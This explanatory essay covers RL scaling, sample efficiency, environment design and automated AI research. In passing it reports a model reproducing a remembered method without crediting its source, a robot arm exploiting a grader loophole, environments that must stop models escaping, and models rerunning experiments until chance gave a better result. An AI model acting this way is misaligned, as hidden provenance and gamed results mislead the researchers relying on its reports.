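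Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and remembered details of it. Astra got the best score of all by rebuilding part of the method, without saying where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. Knowing the idea wasn't enough for either model to match the original result, perhaps partly because SDPO is sensitive to details such as how fast the self-teacher changes.

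This is a single task, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better on it than models from a year earlier would have. But it bears directly on the hope that automated researchers will solve sample efficiency, because in October 2026, models given thousands of dollars' worth of computing couldn't reproduce one modest step toward solving it.

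## Would broader training tasks be enough, or is a new way of learning needed?

A model that learns more from each rollout will master its training tasks sooner, but it may still be poor at other tasks. In his interview with Sutskever, Patel described two ways to respond when a model wins programming competitions but shows bad judgment about a real codebase. Developers can add environments so that the model also practices building many kinds of applications, or they can look for a method that lets a model practice in one environment and get better at something else. Companies are mostly adding environments, but Sutskever thinks they will need a method that generalizes in this way.

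### Repeating the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for broader training in Patel's 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*. He still holds the view he wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", that clever new methods matter little and progress depends on a few ingredients. These include compute, plenty of varied data, long training, and an objective that keeps working as training grows, such as predicting the next token or reaching a goal in RL.

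Amodei's main evidence is the early history of language models. GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of text, which he remembers as fan fiction, and models of that period generalized poorly to other kinds of writing. GPT-2 trained on web pages linked from Reddit and began to generalize. Given a list of house prices and floor areas, it would continue the pattern with a crude linear regression, although it had never seen that exact task. RL began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks, so he expects it to generalize in the same way. He says Anthropic already sees log-linear gains on a wide variety of RL tasks.

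Patel asked why companies pay for environments that teach a model to use the messaging program Slack if models will soon learn such things on the fly. Amodei replied that Anthropic wants enough variety for the model to generalize. It isn't trying to cover every skill, just as pretraining doesn't cover every possible sentence.

The analogy with GPT-2 is weakest on the source of variety. A web crawler collects text on thousands of subjects that nobody had to choose, and one grader, which checks predictions against the actual next token, works for all of them. Every RL environment needs its own grader, and somebody has to decide to build it. Texts on unrelated subjects also share a language and many facts, while fixing a spreadsheet and negotiating a contract may have little in common. GPT-2 is good evidence that breadth can produce generalization, but it doesn't show how much breadth RL would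 need.

Companies could use their own training records to check whether broader RL training generalizes, as broader training on text prediction did. If it does, a model trained in a thousand environments should start the next one with a higher pass rate, and need fewer rollouts to master it, than a model trained in a hundred. If the model needs just as many rollouts, it is learning each skill separately. Outsiders mostly see the demand for new environments, which is consistent with both possibilities.

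Amodei was 90% confident that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His remaining doubt was partly about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He said that models already generalize substantially from tasks that can be checked automatically to tasks that can't. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees but adds that results are weaker outside the training tasks. This qualified view fits the transfer experiments, in which training on mathematics helped with programming but not reliably with law or medicine.

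### What it takes to build an environment

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Dylan Patel and AJ of the research firm SemiAnalysis explain why environments are hard to produce in quantity. An environment has to respond quickly, because the model waits after every action. It also has to survive crashes, save its progress, handle many rollouts at once and keep the model from escaping. On tasks that use websites, the model also runs into captchas and anti-bot scripts, which appear unpredictably and make failures hard to diagnose.

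Flaws in the grader are a separate problem from the range of training tasks. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Engineers often discover such loopholes only after a model has exploited them.

Long tasks also slow down training. If a rollout takes three hours and developers wait for a full batch before each update, they get eight updates a day. At that rate, R1-Zero's 10,400 training updates would take about three and a half years. Developers can shorten this by generating new rollouts while the model is still training. But some of those rollouts then come from older versions of the model, and training only works if they aren't too outdated.

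Published counts of training tasks leave out much of the work. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of RL for its Qwen3 models. Each pair had to be new to that part of the training and as hard as possible while still within the model's reach, and the set had to cover a broad range of subjects. Finding such questions takes extensive filtering and many trial runs of the model. Alibaba then ran another stage of RL in more than 20 areas but did not publish the number of samples.

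Patel and AJ expect companies to extend RL to hundreds of specialized areas. If each area takes hundreds of experts, as Dwarkesh Patel says each skill now does, companies would need tens of thousands of people. If each area cost $10 million, a figure made up for illustration, 500 areas would cost $5 billion. The largest companies could pay that, but an economy contains far more than 500 areas as narrow as drafting securities filings. Broader training therefore depends on models generalizing to areas they weren't trained on to keep its costs down.

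Grading rubrics can bring training closer to the tests. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write grading criteria for HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Patel and AJ point out that a company can use RL to improve anything it can measure this way. That is good for medical answers, but it can also turn a test into a training target, which Sutskever suspects has happened elsewhere.

### Problems that change with the model

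Generating tasks is an obvious way to reduce the work. In *DÉJÀQ*, Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite the mathematics problems it was training on. They began with templates for grade-school word problems and sorted the problems by setting, such as economic or scientific. The model could then make a new version by moving a problem to another setting, adding an irrelevant sentence, or changing the mathematics and working out a new answer.

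A new problem replaced an old one in its category only if it had a higher learnability score:

$$\ell = p(1-p)$$

Here *p* is the model's pass rate on the problem. The score is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% and about 0.01 at 1%. Twice the score is the chance that two rollouts get different results, so the score favors problems that give GRPO different results to compare. The researchers let old scores decay and measured them again as the model improved. This works as an automatic curriculum of increasingly hard problems.

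They compared the full method with training on the original templates, chosen either at random or by learnability. All versions started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that already followed instructions. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Test | Before RL | Templates chosen at random | Templates chosen by learnability | Evolving problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems like the templates | 88.0 | 85.4 | 87.6 | 94.1 |
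| With one more clause | 77.4 | 63.4 | 64.2 | 83.7 |
| With two more clauses | 62.6 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 65.5 |
| MATH-500 | 68.0 | 62.6 | 63.2 | 69.6 |
| Varied problems written by GPT-5 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 79.6 | 89.0 |

Training on evolving problems clearly improved the model on problems close to its training. On the last two tests, which are the least like the templates, it gained only 1.6 and 2.4 points over the starting model, within the margins of error of about four and three points respectively. But it scored about seven points higher on both than the model trained on randomly chosen templates. On these tests, the main benefit of variety was to protect the model from the damage done by narrow training. Choosing problems by pass rate did not protect it when the problems all came from the same templates.

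The generated problems were often faulty. Röpke and colleagues had another model, GPT-5 mini, check them. When the untrained model wrote the problems, about 22% were invalid if it changed only the setting, and 44% if it used all three kinds of change. When the trained models wrote them, around 36% were invalid in both cases.

Learnability scores filtered out invalid problems at first, but after training the highest-scoring problems were increasingly likely to be invalid. The researchers suspect that good new problems become scarce as the model improves, so invalid ones make up a larger share. Ambiguity probably contributes. In one example, a bank of fog crosses a 72-mile city and slows "uniformly" to half its starting speed. If it slows evenly over time, the crossing takes 384 minutes, which is the listed answer. If it slows evenly over distance, the crossing takes about 399 minutes. A model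 that chose each reading half the time would give this problem the highest possible learnability score, even though becoming more skilled would not help it determine which answer the grader would accept.

Röpke and colleagues propose training the problem-writer as well. The writer could earn a reward for valid problems that the solver gets right about half the time, which would make training a form of self-play. Sutskever was once interested in self-play because it uses compute to create training data without human examples. But he told Patel that competition between agents, at least in its older form, is "too narrow" and mainly develops skills such as negotiation and strategy. He thinks self-play continues in setups where one model earns rewards for finding mistakes in another's work. A pass rate near one half keeps the rewards informative, but it doesn't make the tasks worth learning, since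 a model could keep practicing on slightly harder fog problems indefinitely.

None of this tests Amodei's claim directly. Amodei expects a model to do well in games it has never played, but DéjàQ varied the problems within one kind of mathematics, and the Procgen agents practiced on many levels of a single game. A better test would train copies of a model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of environment, giving each copy the same total number of rollouts, then compare them on kinds that none of the copies had seen.

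### A different way of learning

Sutskever thinks people have a better general method of learning than models do, and he doubts that making everything a hundred times larger would transform AI. He said companies like scaling because adding compute and data to a known recipe reliably gives a better model, while research may give nothing. When Patel asked what the better method was, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He also allowed that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make people harder to imitate. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

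He won't describe his idea, so outsiders can't test it. His argument is evidence that something is missing, but it gives no reason to favor any particular remedy.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading RL researchers, made a more specific proposal in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They want to keep RL but have agents learn mainly from long streams of their own interaction with the world instead of from human-written text. The rewards would come from measured results, such as a user's heart rate or exam scores, rather than a person's opinion of the agent's actions.

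In the interview with Amodei, Patel paraphrased an objection of Sutton's, warning that he might have it wrong. The objection was that something with the core of human learning wouldn't need specially built environments to learn Excel or a web browser, so companies are scaling the wrong thing. Amodei agreed that the difference in sample efficiency was a puzzle but guessed that it wouldn't matter. He places pretraining and RL between human evolution and the learning a person does in a lifetime. The learning a model does within a conversation would then lie between a person's long-term and short-term learning. This comparison doesn't solve the puzzle, but the recent results on unfamiliar games support his view that trained models can adapt quickly.

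The alternatives to more environments fall under a few headings, and researchers have already demonstrated parts of each.

**Continual learning** means that a model keeps learning after its release. Sutskever's imagined 15-year-old would learn a job this way, through trial and error. Models can already do some of this by keeping notes, which is how the newest ones improved over ten rounds of Epoch's board game. Changing the weights would let a model absorb more than fits in its notes, but it is harder. Customers seldom grade each piece of work, and a lesson from one customer may be wrong for another. New training can also damage old abilities, though RL does less damage than supervised fine-tuning. Patel imagines copies of a model learning every job at once and merging what they learn, but neither interview gives an example of a system that does this.

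**Learning from observation** would use what happens during a task as well as the final score. People often learn this way. Patel pointed out that Sutskever can mentor researchers by showing them his code and how he thinks, without setting them graded exercises. EfficientZero similarly learned to predict the results of its moves, and self-distillation uses error messages in a similar way. Pretraining is also a kind of learning from observation, but the text mostly records other people's actions, so the model doesn't learn what its own actions would have led to.

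**Meta-learning** trains a model to learn quickly. Ordinary RL rewards a good attempt. Meta-learning can instead reward a good final attempt after several earlier ones on the same task:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\, R(y_K \mid y_1, r_1, \dots, y_{K-1}, r_{K-1}) \,\right]$$

Here *y<sub>k</sub>* is the model's *k*th attempt, *r<sub>k</sub>* is that attempt's result, and *R* is the reward for the last attempt, which the model makes with all the earlier ones in its context.

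Suppose a prize is hidden behind one of four doors in each task and stays there for four attempts. A model with no memory of its earlier attempts finds the prize 25% of the time. A model that remembers them can try a new door after each failure and return to the right one once it finds it, so its chance of success rises from 25% on the first attempt to 50%, 75% and 100% on the next three. The prize's position changes between tasks, so the only useful thing to learn across tasks is how to search.

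Developers can train a model across several attempts at a task without changing the policy-gradient formula, by treating the whole series as one long rollout. This makes Amodei's and Sutskever's positions less opposed, because a sufficiently varied set of environments, with several attempts at each, might teach a model to learn. The broader tasks would then have produced the new way of learning. But credit assignment gets harder, because one reward now covers several attempts. The newest models improve within a session, but outsiders can't tell whether developers trained them to do so.

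### What has algorithmic progress consisted of?

If learning methods were improving quickly, Sutskever's missing principle might arrive through ordinary progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how quickly pretraining methods have improved. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public text dataset and a published recipe for building and training a model. They trained small models with different combinations of dataset and recipe, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

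Better text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they would reduce it by a factor of about 44.

These savings are in compute, which is different from sample efficiency. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the best number of training tokens grows roughly as compute to the power 0.55, so a 3.7-fold saving in compute corresponds to about half as many tokens. Six years of published improvements to models would therefore have closed very little of the gap in sample efficiency between models and people, which is a factor of tens of thousands. Better text also reduces the number of tokens a model needs, but it doesn't improve the model's ability to learn, just as a better textbook doesn't improve a student's.

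Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on models mattered little. Much of that research made larger training runs possible, a benefit that can't be seen in small models. Careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which have room to store a lot of mediocre text. Their experiment didn't test synthetic data and covered only pretraining.

OpenAI's record of pretraining shows a sudden change in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's measurements of log-perplexity, a model's average surprise at each token of unseen text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose from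 37% to 40% and then 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

This is a large acceleration, but it could have several causes. In the Chinchilla formula, loss falls if a company adds parameters or tokens, or if a better method lowers the constants. A chart of loss against release date can't separate these causes. The unseen text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so training on more code, or on code in a similar style, could lower the loss without making the model a better learner in general. Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), but notes that the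 test text is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during this period.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives an account that would explain the timing of the jump without any new principle of learning. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas all at once, and then used computing power that was already available.

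For the dispute over RL, the flat part of the record matters as much as the steep part. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after the base model and from the shift to long reasoning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the general point that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL at all. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists some of his figures:

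| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

On an index that combines benchmark scores, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though it was almost no better at predicting text. GPT-4.5 predicted text much better than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher. Across three versions of Claude Sonnet, the index rose from 130 to 140 while prediction loss stayed nearly the same. These figures are strong evidence against the claim that RL adds little, but they don't show whether it adds general ability, because companies may have trained for the benchmarks in the index.

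Open models show a similar split. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that capability at a given pretraining loss has risen about half as fast (35% to 75%) as capability at the open frontier overall. So about half of the recent progress in open models came from something other than better text prediction.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports, so a huge increase in training compute can't explain their gains. Algorithmic progress usually means getting more ability from the same compute, and better data, RL and environments can all contribute to that. Kaplan's account is good evidence that ideas have mattered more than outsiders assumed,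 but not that models now need fewer examples to learn a new skill.

### Could automated researchers find the missing method?

AI companies hope that automated researchers will solve sample inefficiency. Pachocki wrote that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent series in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

Patel and Han report a remark by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that many past improvements in training text are the kind that automated researchers could find by experiment. These researchers could filter the text in a new way, train a model on it and check whether the score rises. If most progress in pretraining came from data, automation could speed up most of that progress without anyone discovering a better learning method.

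In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organizations remained quite unsure how to interpret it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) interprets the assessment as showing that AI labor has roughly doubled the pace of progress without yet being limited by a shortage of compute for experiments, though he considers such a shortage plausible later.

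The speed-up may be evidence for the power of scaling RL rather than for automated research. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, its pseudonymous author points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the first change. The second may also have come from large-scale RL, which would have reached Anthropic a year later.

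Whether automated researchers could find a new principle depends partly on how much compute it takes to recognize one. Sutskever told Patel that the bottleneck is now ideas. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that began the deep-learning boom, needed two chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was introduced in a paper whose experiments each used at most 64. If the next principle takes similarly few chips to recognize, automated researchers could test thousands of candidates with a modest amount of compute.

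But some improvements show their full benefit only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson describes a hypothetical technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Researchers who tested it only on small models might discard it. Davidson still expects this to be only a small obstacle. He argues that companies probably measure their progress every few months, so little of the progress they measure depended on having more compute.

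The experiments also need a score that measures what the researchers want to improve. Researchers can get a clear measure of training loss within hours or days, but generalization is harder to measure. The test has to consist of tasks unlike anything in training, and automated researchers that try thousands of methods against the same test will start to overfit to it. In Epoch's trial, two models reran their experiments until they got a better result by chance. A large supply of environments that developers keep entirely out of training would give automated researchers a better test, so Sutskever's approach may need many of the same environments as Amodei's.
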